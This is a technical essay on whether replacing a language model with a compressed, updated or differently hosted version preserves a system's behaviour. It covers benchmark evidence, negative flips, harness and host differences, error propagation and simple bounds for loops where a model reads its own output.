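People would like to treat a compressed model as interchangeable with the original. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and pruning removes some of the weights. Developers usually check the result with single prompts. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) built ACBench, a benchmark of 12 tasks, and used it to test 15 models under several compression methods. With 4-bit weights, the models lost only 1–3% on tests of tool use and workflow generation (breaking a job down into steps), but 10–15% on what the benchmark classes as real-world applications. In those applications, a model acts over many turns in simulated science experiments, text games and software tools, so its later prompts contain the results of its earlier actions.

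Dong and colleagues had not first established that the compressed models were equivalent to the originals. At best, the compressed models scored nearly as well on tool use and workflows, and the larger loss appeared on other tasks. Unfamiliar prompts may explain that loss, but so may small losses that add up over many calls. An extra 1.5% of failures at each of ten necessary steps comes to about 14%, even if every prompt is of a familiar kind. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The real-world tests are also small, with 20 to 90 environments each, compared with at least 487 items for each tool-use skill.

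Dong and colleagues also compared how compressed and original models rank the possible next tokens. For Phi-3.5, a small model, the rankings agreed less reliably on the three most likely tokens than on the ten most likely. They ran their models at settings that always pick the most likely token, so two models that rank the top two tokens in opposite order produce different text from that point on.

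Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, isolated the effect of earlier turns by pairing nine models with one another. In each pair, the first model wrote every assistant turn except the last, and the second wrote the last. They compared the result with conversations that the second model had written alone, using 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, a model answers ten successive questions about a passage, and the score measures word overlap with a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements such as a length or a keyword, and the final reply succeeds only if it meets all of them.

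Changing which model wrote the earlier turns moved the success rate on Multi-IF by between −8 and +13 percentage points, and the CoQA score by up to about 4 points in either direction. Of the 72 ordered pairs of different models, 16 showed a statistically significant change on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce three or four on each. On CoQA the passage stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model writing the last turn had the evidence it needed. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that this model sometimes stays consistent with the earlier answers when it should go back to the passage.

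A model's own score doesn't predict how well it will continue a conversation that another model began. On CoQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.778 and 0.774 when each wrote the whole conversation. After turns by GPT-5-nano, a small model, they scored 0.758 and 0.730, so the gap grew from 0.004 to 0.028. This is close to a counterexample to the claim that equal scores stay equal in a larger system, but a weak one. Each model's drop was significant on its own, but the margins of error around the scores are wider than the new gap between them. Other pairs keep similar scores. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both score about 0.724 alone, and they remain within about 0.011 of each other after turns by any of the other seven models.

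Switching models mid-conversation can affect performance even when both belong to the same family. Within the GPT-5 family, switching had almost no effect on CoQA, but on Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano's success rate was about 10 points higher when a larger GPT-5 model had written the earlier turns. Many of the other changes were also improvements. After a mid-conversation upgrade, the new version may do better or worse than it did when tested on its own.

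Khraishi and colleagues gave each model one number for how its turns affect the model that continues the conversation, and another for how it responds to other models' turns. Adding the earlier model's first number, the later model's second number and a constant accounts for 70% of the variation between pairs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The first number is fairly similar on the two benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.6. The second has a correlation of only about 0.2, so measuring how a model responds to other models' turns on one kind of task gives little indication of how it will respond on another.

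Added text can change answers even when it carries no relevant information. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill the blank in 360 sentence templates, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair", with a masculine or a feminine pronoun. They gave each sentence alone, and then after one extra sentence, which had four versions. Two versions were about the same two people and used "his" or "her" for the person the blank didn't refer to, in this case the customer. The other two were unrelated and contained no pronoun.

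Adding sentences about the customer shifted the answers about the mechanic in every model that Kumar and colleagues tested, even though the customer's gender is irrelevant to the mechanic's. Without these additions, the models' choices correlated with cultural stereotypes about the roles. When a sentence about the other person came first, this correlation weakened or vanished, and the pronoun in that sentence became the best predictor of the answer.

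Measuring such effects once may not be enough to correct for them. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model's answers could be explained by a fixed leaning for each sentence, which the extra pronoun shifts in one direction. In 19–52% of cases, depending on the model, no such explanation fits, and the answer depends on the particular combination of sentences. These experiments tested one model at a time, so they are evidence of sensitivity, not a counterexample to any equivalence. Two models that agree on the bare sentences might shift in the same way and still agree, but their agreement on the bare sentences gives little reason to expect this.

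### Equal scores, different answers

A comparison that reports only an average score can also hide differences between two models on the prompts it did include. Suppose a company updates the model it uses to read ten fields from each invoice, and a later step makes the payment using three of them: the amount, the currency and the account number. On a test invoice, the old version gets only the contact name and the purchase-order number wrong. The new version corrects both mistakes but gets the currency and the account number wrong. Each version scores eight out of ten, but only the old one leads to a correct payment.

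A negative flip is an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. The invoice has two, and two flips from wrong to right cancel them in the average. When two versions have the same score, they have equal numbers of flips in each direction, and the share of negative flips can't exceed the share of right answers or the share of wrong ones. Two versions that both score 95% can have negative flips on at most 5% of the questions. If both score 50%, the limit is half the questions, and they could have no right answers in common.

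Researchers first studied negative flips in classifiers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to language models such as Llama 1 and Llama 2. It covers developers who train a small add-on, called an adapter, to fit a general model to one task, and who have to retrain the adapter when the general model changes. Echterhoff and colleagues found negative flips across a range of tasks and updates, even when the adapter's training procedure stayed the same.

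They also argued for counting cases in which both versions are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to work around the old mistakes. Software can work around old mistakes too. If the old version always left an unreadable account number blank, a later step can catch the blank and ask a person. If the new version guesses instead, both versions are wrong on that field, but the later step no longer catches the error.

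Their training method tries to keep the new model's improvements and undo its flips. It begins with the adapter for the new model and trains it further on the task data, one token at a time. Where the adapter already predicts the right token, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the new model. Where it predicts a wrong one, training pulls them towards those of the old model. In symbols, the method minimises

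(1/n) Σ [mᵢ · KL(old ‖ adapter) + (1 − mᵢ) · KL(new ‖ adapter)], summing over the n tokens,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at token i, and mᵢ is 1 if the adapter's prediction for that token is wrong and 0 otherwise. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for instance in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. More than half of the flips thus remained even in the best case. The method also needs both models' token probabilities and the ability to train the new model, which a customer of a closed commercial model usually doesn't have.

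More recent updates still cause many flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates of open models on six benchmarks. Some of their results are below. (They divide the number of flips by the number of answers that the old version got right, while Echterhoff and colleagues divide by the number of all items. The invoice has a flip rate of 25% by the first measure and 20% by the second.)

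| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Right before | Of these, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | MMLU-Pro | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28%) |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | MATH (competition problems) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55%) |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | MBPP (short programs) | +2.2 | 257 | 26 (10%) |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (3%) |

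The two versions of Llama score almost the same on MMLU-Pro, yet the newer one gets more than a quarter of the older one's right answers wrong. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the older version got fewer than a third of the 3,000 questions right. The older Qwen model got about nine in ten GSM8K questions right, and the update lost few of those answers. When two versions have nearly equal scores, the newer one therefore loses the largest share of the older one's right answers on tasks that are hard for the models.

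If a company could predict the flips, it could send the risky requests to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested the new model's confidence in its answer as a warning sign, along with measures of how differently the two versions rate the same text. They scored each sign by how often it ranks a random flip as riskier than a random answer that didn't flip. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

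On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82–0.85 as a sign, but only among questions the old version was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which a running system normally lacks, the score fell to 0.59–0.63. On harder mathematics and on code, the differences between the versions more often added useful information. For one update on a small code benchmark, confidence alone did worse than guessing, at 0.42. No sign was best for all tasks or updates, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

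Sheng and Lu then simulated a system that sends the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. One of the three cases they report in detail shows a clear gain. In the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on the same small code benchmark, the system caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In an update of Llama, it caught 31% but accuracy didn't change, because the system also lost answers that only the new version got right. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a company choosing them in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The company would also have to keep the old version running, which the vendor in the opening example is about to make impossible.

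### The same models in different harnesses

Two models may score the same inside one system and very differently inside another. In *RACE-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three coding agents, each with its own harness, to add features to existing software. They ran each agent with three different models on 100 tasks and counted a task as solved if the program then passed its tests.

| Agent | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-4.7 | GPT-5.2 |
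|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | 29% | 19% | 37% |
| TraeAgent | 52% | 72% | 77% |
| mini-SWE-Agent | 71% | 79% | 71% |

No model comes first in all three agents. GLM-4.7 has the lowest score in AutoCodeRover and the highest in mini-SWE-Agent. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 tie in mini-SWE-Agent but are 25 points apart in TraeAgent. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once, so GLM-4.7's lead in mini-SWE-Agent could easily be chance, but a gap of 25 tasks in 100 is much harder to explain that way. Of the experiments here, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 are the clearest case of two models that score equally in one surrounding system and differently in another.

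Part of the reason is what each harness lets a model do. When Liu and colleagues inspected failed runs of TraeAgent with DeepSeek V3.2, they found many in which the agent had hung after opening an interactive session that waited for keystrokes. TraeAgent produced a change that could be applied to the software on 80% of the 100 tasks with DeepSeek V3.2 and 90% with GPT-5.2. This gap can't be the whole explanation, because 65% of the changes that could be applied passed the tests with DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 86% with GPT-5.2.

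The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out as they play. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but with maximum effort in both harnesses the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%.

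Both scores belong to the same model, so they show that its score depends on the surrounding system, not that two models failed to be equivalent. Such differences make it easy to draw false conclusions about pairs of models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% with that harness.

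The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also sensitive to the harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% with one that retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again from a partial record. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point in the same direction.

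ARC Prize's results for different effort settings come closer to comparing two components, since the effort setting is part of what one plugs into a system. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at maximum effort. A company that saw only these figures might well choose the low setting. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% and 62.7% at the same two settings. However, the near-tie with the Provider Adapter is weak evidence that the settings were equivalent even there, because scores so close to 100% leave almost no room for a difference to show.

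## Parsers, routers and other parts that depend on the exact form of an output

The engineers' software reads only the first word of each reply. Other software may depend on a bracket, a field name, a position in a list or a number, and replies with the same meaning can differ in any of these.

### One e-mail, two branches

A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The old version of the model replies "refund", then a line break and a polite letter. The new version replies "Refund:" and then much the same letter. The graders call this a tie, which seems reasonable.

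The software cuts off everything after the first space or line break and compares what remains with "refund". With the old version the two match, so the software fetches the order and calls the model again. With the new version what remains is "Refund:", and the capital letter and colon make the comparison fail. The software then takes its default branch, which mails the letter unchanged, promising the customer a refund without looking up her order.

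A programmer can make the comparison ignore capitals and punctuation, but it will still fail if a later version writes "Reimbursement". It can also wrongly accept a reply that begins "Refund not possible after 90 days".

Let g be the parser, a function that turns each completion c into the value the rest of the software uses. Replacing a model with one that is equal in meaning is safe if g(c) = g(c′) whenever completions c and c′ have the same meaning, and if nothing else in the system reads the completion. The kettle example violates the first condition.

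If the rest of the system depends on the completion only through g(c), two models need only be equal after parsing. The induction for exactly equal models then works with g(c) in place of c. Parsing also can't increase the total variation distance, because any event defined by g(c) is also an event defined by c. So the parser in the kettle example didn't create the difference between the versions, which was already in their text. Parsing can reduce the distance, however. The two models that name Canberra in different words are at distance 1 as text, but a program that only searches for the word "Canberra" treats them alike.

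The e-mail system also violates the requirement that nothing else reads the completion, because it copies the model's whole first answer into the second prompt. The new wording could still affect the second call even if the parser were perfect.

Developers run into such differences when they change models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search application that uses a model to write parts of database queries. The application passed all its tests with GPT-4-32k, but 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. The developers had tuned the prompts to the old model, so some loss with any other model was likely. In a small manual check of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some added explanations when the prompt demanded only code, and one wrapped its output in an extra object. Neither paper first established that the models were equivalent,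 so both give evidence only that such systems are sensitive to a change of model.

The form of the request can matter too. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications that had to change models, found that some replacements reject a length limit or temperature setting that the old model accepted. In those cases, changing only the model's name in the configuration doesn't restore service.

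### Kimi K2 at different hosts

Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Customers can buy access from Moonshot or from many other hosts, and they might reasonably expect the same weights to behave the same way everywhere.

Kimi K2 is meant for agents, which act by calling tools. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. A schema specifies which fields the call must contain. The host's software has to find the call in the completion and pass it on.

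Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 fixed requests to each host and computes two metrics. Trigger similarity measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's own service. It is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the host's tool calls that fall on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that fall on requests where the host also called one. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls whose content satisfies the schema.

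The table gives some of the results of November 2025 for the version called K2 0905. (vLLM is an open-source program for running models, which Moonshot tested alongside the commercial hosts.)

| Host | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | (reference) |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% | at least 80% |
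| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84% | 51% |

A trigger similarity of 80% should be judged against the 84% that Moonshot's own service averaged when run repeatedly on the same requests. The model samples its output at random, so even the same service calls tools on somewhat different requests each time. vLLM scored 83.6%, close to that average, yet about a quarter of its tool calls were unusable. Groq's calls were all valid, but it made them on noticeably different requests than Moonshot's service did.

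Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2, so it benefits from a table that ranks its own service first. But vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, by a developer who tracked down the differences, confirms that they were real. In his first attempt, the model made only 248 tool calls on the 4,000 requests, and 218 of those calls were valid.

Most of the failures occurred because a marker was missing from the end of the prompt. A chat template turns a list of messages into one text, with markers that show who is speaking. Kimi K2's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only if the program running it passes a particular option. As a security measure, vLLM passes only options that the template function declares by name. This function accepted the option without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued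 the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

Another fault involved earlier messages that contained no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template handled only plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets.

The last cause was vLLM's parser. In Kimi K2's format, a call to a search tool has an identifier such as "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote "search:2", which any reader would take to mean the same thing. The parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, found none, and discarded the entire call. The model tended to use the short form when earlier calls in the conversation had used it. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all earlier calls before the model reads them.

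After the fixes, vLLM reached the figures in the table. (The account gives 1,007 valid calls in its results and 971 in its text.) Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with the Enforcer, a component that limits the tool names the model can generate to those in the request. Moonshot's perfect schema accuracy is therefore the accuracy of the model and the Enforcer combined.

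Sampling settings can also differ between hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a later version of the verifier, says that wrong settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported.

The hosts said their models used the same published weights, but nobody had shown that the models were equal on any prompts. The case refutes the assumption that components with the same weights are interchangeable. It isn't a counterexample to prompt-level equivalence, because the hosts turned the same request into different prompts.

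### How far a difference travels

vLLM's parser turned a missing prefix into a lost call. In a longer pipeline a difference may also shrink on the way, or grow, or send the run down another route. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, offer a way to measure this. They draw a pipeline as a graph in which each node is a step, such as a model call or a search, and each edge carries one step's output to another.

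They first need a distance between two outputs of the same step. For categories, it is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. For sets of documents, it is the share of their combined documents that appear in only one set. Two sets of 20 documents that share 15 contain 25 different documents in total, 10 of which appear in only one set, so their distance is 10/25 = 0.4. For free text, it is the angle-based distance between the texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

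The sensitivity of the edge from step i to step j is then

σᵢⱼ = the average of dⱼ/dᵢ,

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the distances between the outputs of steps i and j in two runs that differ only in what i sends to j. Pairs with a dᵢ of 0.01 or less don't count. If two versions of a search query differ by 0.1 and the documents they retrieve differ by 0.3, the ratio for that pair is 3. An edge amplifies if its average is above 1 and absorbs if it is below 1.

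To estimate the sensitivity of a whole path, one multiplies along it. Nilayam and Nayak ran a company's conversational assistant three times on each of 500 inputs, with settings meant to give the same output every time, and used the differences that still occurred. One path goes from a model that rewrites the user's question to a document search, then to a planner, then to a composer that writes the reply. The sensitivities are 1.128, 0.295 and 1.069, and their product is 0.356. Measured directly from the first step to the last, the sensitivity was 0.366. (The rewriter reaches the composer by two other routes as well, whose products are 0.32 and 0.35, so the close agreement doesn't show which route carries the difference.)

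Few runs show the mild, steady effect that an average ratio slightly above 1 suggests. From the rewriter to the search, the average ratio is 1.13 but the median is 0.65. On the edges that amplify on average, 52–65% of pairs have a ratio below 1, while 12–23% are above 1.5 and some reach about 7. Changing one word in a query usually does little, but sometimes it changes which documents the search engine returns.

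In a second pipeline, which has a quite different design and may belong to another company, several edges amplify strongly. The largest sensitivity is 9.0, from a planner to a reranker (a step that reorders search results). The edge from the reranker to the model that writes the reply has a sensitivity of 0.34, so it absorbs.

Large sensitivity values can be misleading because they include the later step's own randomness. Nilayam and Nayak also tested a public question-answering pipeline that searches twice, and found a sensitivity of 3.2 from the first search query to the second. But even when the first query didn't change, the second differed by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.31 over all pairs. Dividing this background variation by a small difference in the first query gives a large ratio, so much of the apparent amplification between the two queries probably comes from randomness in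 the second step.

Sensitivities don't capture cases where a run takes a different route. Nilayam and Nayak say that two runs diverge structurally if the system chooses different next steps in them, such as searching again or composing the answer. In the conversational assistant, 12.9% of pairs of runs on the same input diverged in this way, compared with 37.5% when Nilayam and Nayak swapped the rewriter's prompt for another variant.

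The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the higher one comes from 115 inputs selected for being close to a decision boundary. Nilayam and Nayak swapped prompt variants, and their result is evidence that the pipeline is sensitive to how its rewriter phrases things. A new model version might well phrase things differently too, but they didn't test one.

The question-answering pipeline showed no structural divergence in 1,500 pairs because it is a fixed chain with no branches, so none was possible. The texts passing through it still varied.

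The bifurcation threshold of a step is the smallest difference in its output that changes the run's route. For the rewriter, Nilayam and Nayak estimate it at about 0.25, though the true value may be lower because they had few rewrites less than 0.4 apart. When the swapped prompt changed the route, the planner's output typically moved by only about 0.01, but the change was in a category that decides the next action. A small distance between outputs therefore doesn't indicate that the route will stay the same unless the distance measure gives such fields heavy weight.

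A company could compare this threshold with the distance between the old and new versions' outputs. But the sensitivities and thresholds describe the pipeline as it was when someone measured it, and Nilayam and Nayak advise estimating sensitivities again after a large change of model. Figures from the old version are therefore least certain after a large change, which is also when the company most needs them.

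Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, build a similar model for groups of agents that pass messages to each other. They insert an error into the material that the agents receive, and a separate language model scores how much each agent's input and output change. It gives separate scores for several kinds of error, such as false facts and fabricated content. For each agent they fit two matrices:

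change in input = A × (inserted error and changes in earlier agents' outputs),

change in output = M × (change in input).

For example, M can represent that false facts in an agent's input lead to fabricated content in its output. Yu and colleagues then apply the matrices in the order in which the agents ran, using each predicted output change as the change in the next agent's input. They need only the size of the inserted error and the record of which agent sent messages to which to predict the change in the final answer.

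They tested this on six ways of organising the agents, with three Qwen models. The chained model's predicted effects had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with an average of 0.47 for a single matrix fitted directly from the inserted error to the final answer. The chained model was only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 compared with 0.25–0.26 for the single matrix. A company could therefore use it to find out which arrangement is more fragile, but not to measure reliably how fragile it is.

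This model takes the steps of the run as given, so it can't predict that an error will change the route, and route changes were a large part of the effect in the conversational assistant. But it distinguishes kinds of error, while QUIVER reduces the difference on each edge to one number. Both describe how one system reacts to a disturbance. Predicting the effect of a model swap would also require measuring the disturbance the new version causes and allowing for the new version reacting differently to its inputs.

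### Parts fitted to the old component

If a later part works well only because it was fitted to the old component, even a better component can make the system worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed this for image models of the kind used in self-driving cars. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it makes a model better at its own task but makes a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained on the new outputs.

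In Wu and colleagues' system, one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. An improved distance model reduced the error, on its own measure, from 1.28 to 1.21. After Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors, average precision fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for one car detector, from 33.6 to 32.8 for another, and from 34.4 to 27.6 for one pedestrian detector. Another pedestrian detector hardly changed.

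They trace these losses to different causes. Car detection got worse because the new distance model was better for nearby objects but worse for distant ones, and most cars in the images are fairly far away. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved, but the training images also included distant pedestrians, whose estimates had become noisier. Wu and colleagues suspect this noise made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model gave better results than the old one. Even so, the detector that had fallen to 27.6 only got back to 34.2, about where it was before the update.

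Wu and colleagues also describe a system in which two earlier models make opposite errors and a later model has learned to cancel them out. If a new version of one of the earlier models corrects its error, the errors no longer cancel.

Language-model judges, which grade texts so that a pipeline can select or reject them, are a current example. The cut-off and the prompt usually stay the same when a new judge replaces the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied three updates of open models by having the old and new versions score the same proposals for machine-learning research. The table gives their results, including how much of the top-scoring 30% changed.

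| Update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a text x by the formula

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) lists the judge's separate assessments, such as soundness and novelty, w gives their weights, b shifts the weighted sum up or down, and g converts the result into a score. If an update changes only b, the proposals keep their order and moving the cut-off corrects for the change. If it changes the direction of w, some proposals swap places. No conversion of old scores into new ones can undo this, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different ones. If g becomes nearly flat, almost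 all proposals get the same score.

The Mistral update is an example of a flat g. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so tie-breaking largely decides which of them make the top 30%. All of its replies parsed, and its written comments were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it still found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. Someone comparing only the two versions' comments could easily call them equal in meaning. The failure also depends on the prompt. Paraphrasing the instructions restored some of the spread, and the new version's scores still separated good work from bad on a set of code reviews.

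The Gemma versions before and after the update come closer to having equal scores. The average score moved by an amount that could be due to chance, but 39% of the selected proposals changed. This is a weak counterexample because the average may have moved by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation. The judges also sampled their scores at random, so running the old judge twice would change some of the selected proposals too.

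Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report a better-supported near-tie in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They compared four successive releases of MiniMax, a commercial model, as judges on three sets of paired answers. The accuracy of neighbouring releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. They didn't compare which individual texts a pipeline would select with each release, which would reveal any negative flips of the kind described earlier.

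Changing a judge's prompt can have a larger effect than any of these updates. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, one judge gave the same eight saved outputs an average score of 0, 8 or 10 out of 10, depending on the version of the grading prompt.

### Steps that remove differences

Many steps in a pipeline make differences smaller. In the question-answering pipeline that Nilayam and Nayak tested, the edge from the last search to the answer has a sensitivity of 0.28, presumably because different documents often support the same answer. Developers can add such steps on purpose. In the conversational assistant, small changes in the planner's output sometimes changed a category and led to entirely different replies. For borderline cases, the team added a way of composing replies that suits both categories. They report, without giving figures, that repeated runs then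 took the same route more often.

Asking for the format explicitly also helps. In *Prompt-Level Drift*, 34 of 48 outputs broke the required structure when the instructions only implied it, compared with 8 of 48 when the instructions spelled it out. Constrained decoding goes further by allowing, at each token, only continuations that can still lead to a valid output, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Moonshot AI recommends this to the hosts of Kimi K2. Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a tool call, but not that the model calls the right tool or calls one at the right time. Groq's figures show how large the gap between valid form and correct use can be.

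Rescaling can even enlarge a difference. Suppose an e-mail is so vague that both versions of the e-mail model reply with a question 98% of the time. In the remaining 2%, the old version writes "refund" and the new one "complaint", so the versions are 0.02-close on this e-mail. If the developers make the software reject any reply that doesn't begin with a permitted category and query the model again until one does, the software always returns "refund" with the old version and "complaint" with the new one. The distance is then 1. Constrained decoding has the same effect here if each category is a single token.

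In general, if two versions are at distance ε on a prompt, the distance between their valid replies is at most ε/q, where q is the probability of a valid reply from whichever version gives valid replies more often. When nearly all replies are valid, q is close to 1, so enforcing the format can barely increase the distance. When valid replies are rare, enforcing the format makes the models give answers they would otherwise hardly ever give, and the versions may disagree completely on those answers. Sending invalid replies to a person instead avoids this problem, because the check is then just another parser and the distance stays at 0.02 or less.

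How a system handles invalid replies can also affect a measurement. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and their software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points from the first verdicts to the final ones. They hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from replies becoming readable.

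A fallback can also hide a difference that someone needed to see. *When the Model Retires* confirmed 180 model changes by hand. In 14 of them, the failure was silent because the application caught the error from a retired model and returned something harmless-looking. One application that identifies dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

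## Loops in which a model reads its own output

The e-mail software puts the model's first answer into the prompt for the second call and then stops. Other systems feed output back for hundreds of calls, such as an agent that reads a record of its earlier steps or an assistant that keeps rewriting its stored notes. In such a loop, one small difference between two versions of a model can affect every later prompt. The bound nε still holds after n calls, but in a loop that never stops it soon exceeds 1, and it can't be used to work out where the loop settles.

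### How far apart two loops can settle

Suppose the software keeps a short note on each customer. After every e-mail, the model reads the current note and the new e-mail, then writes the next note. If the e-mails are random and independent of what came before, the notes form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. A loop that keeps its whole history in the prompt is also a Markov chain, with the history as its state, and so is a conversation between two models. The weights stay fixed in all these loops, unlike in loops that train a model on its own output.

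Assume that the old and new versions are ε-close, meaning that for any current note, the distributions of their next notes differ by at most ε in total variation distance. Assume also that if we start the loop with the old version from two different distributions over notes, each step shrinks the distance between them to at most δ times its previous size, for some δ below 1.

Let dₜ be the distance between the two loops' notes after t steps. If both loops used the old version for the next step, forgetting would reduce the distance to at most δdₜ. Giving the second loop the new version instead adds at most ε. So

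dₜ₊₁ ≤ δdₜ + ε.

If both loops start from the same note, then d₀ is 0, and applying the inequality repeatedly gives

dₜ ≤ ε(1 + δ + … + δᵗ⁻¹) ≤ ε/(1 − δ).

This limit grows like tε at first, then levels off because old differences fade as quickly as new ones arise. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.9, the distance never exceeds 0.01.

The limit applies to the note at any one moment, not to the whole history of the run. If an agent aborts for good at the first empty reply, the effect of that reply never fades, so δ is 1 and the formula gives no limit.

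Slow forgetting is almost as bad, because small differences between versions can build up over many rewritings. Suppose the only part of the note that matters is a label, "routine" or "urgent". The old version changes either label to the other with probability 0.001 at each rewriting, so in the long run each label appears half the time. The new version changes "routine" to "urgent" with probability 0.002 and "urgent" to "routine" with probability 0.001. In the long run a loop switches equally often in both directions, so the new version's notes are labeled "routine" one third of the time and "urgent" two thirds. The versions' probabilities never differ by more than 0.001 on a single call, but their long-run shares of urgent notes differ by 0.167.

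For two labels, δ is 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities, if that sum is at most 1. The table gives four pairs of versions, all with ε = 0.001.

| Old version, either way | New version, to "urgent" / to "routine" | Long-run difference | Limit ε/(1 − δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.301 / 0.3 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 / 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
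| 0.001 | 0.002 / 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the difference stays below the limit because the versions differ only on routine notes. In the fourth row, the versions differ by 0.001 on both kinds of note, and the difference in the loop reaches the limit exactly because the new version never removes an urgent label.

The faithful copying that makes a loop look reliable also makes the influence of its starting note fade slowly, so a short test is unlikely to reveal the problem. If both loops in the third row start from a routine note, the difference between them is about 0.01 after ten calls and 0.08 after a hundred. It peaks at 0.21 after about 700 calls, then settles at 0.167. Testing single calls doesn't help much either. In 2,000 tests that begin with a routine note, we would expect two label changes from the old version and four from the new one, a gap that often arises by chance.

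For whole texts, the worst-case δ is hard to determine and can easily be 1. If the model is set to always pick the most likely token, a difference between two notes may persist through every later step. The formula is more useful for a single property of the text, such as a label or a tone, when that property roughly follows a chain of its own.

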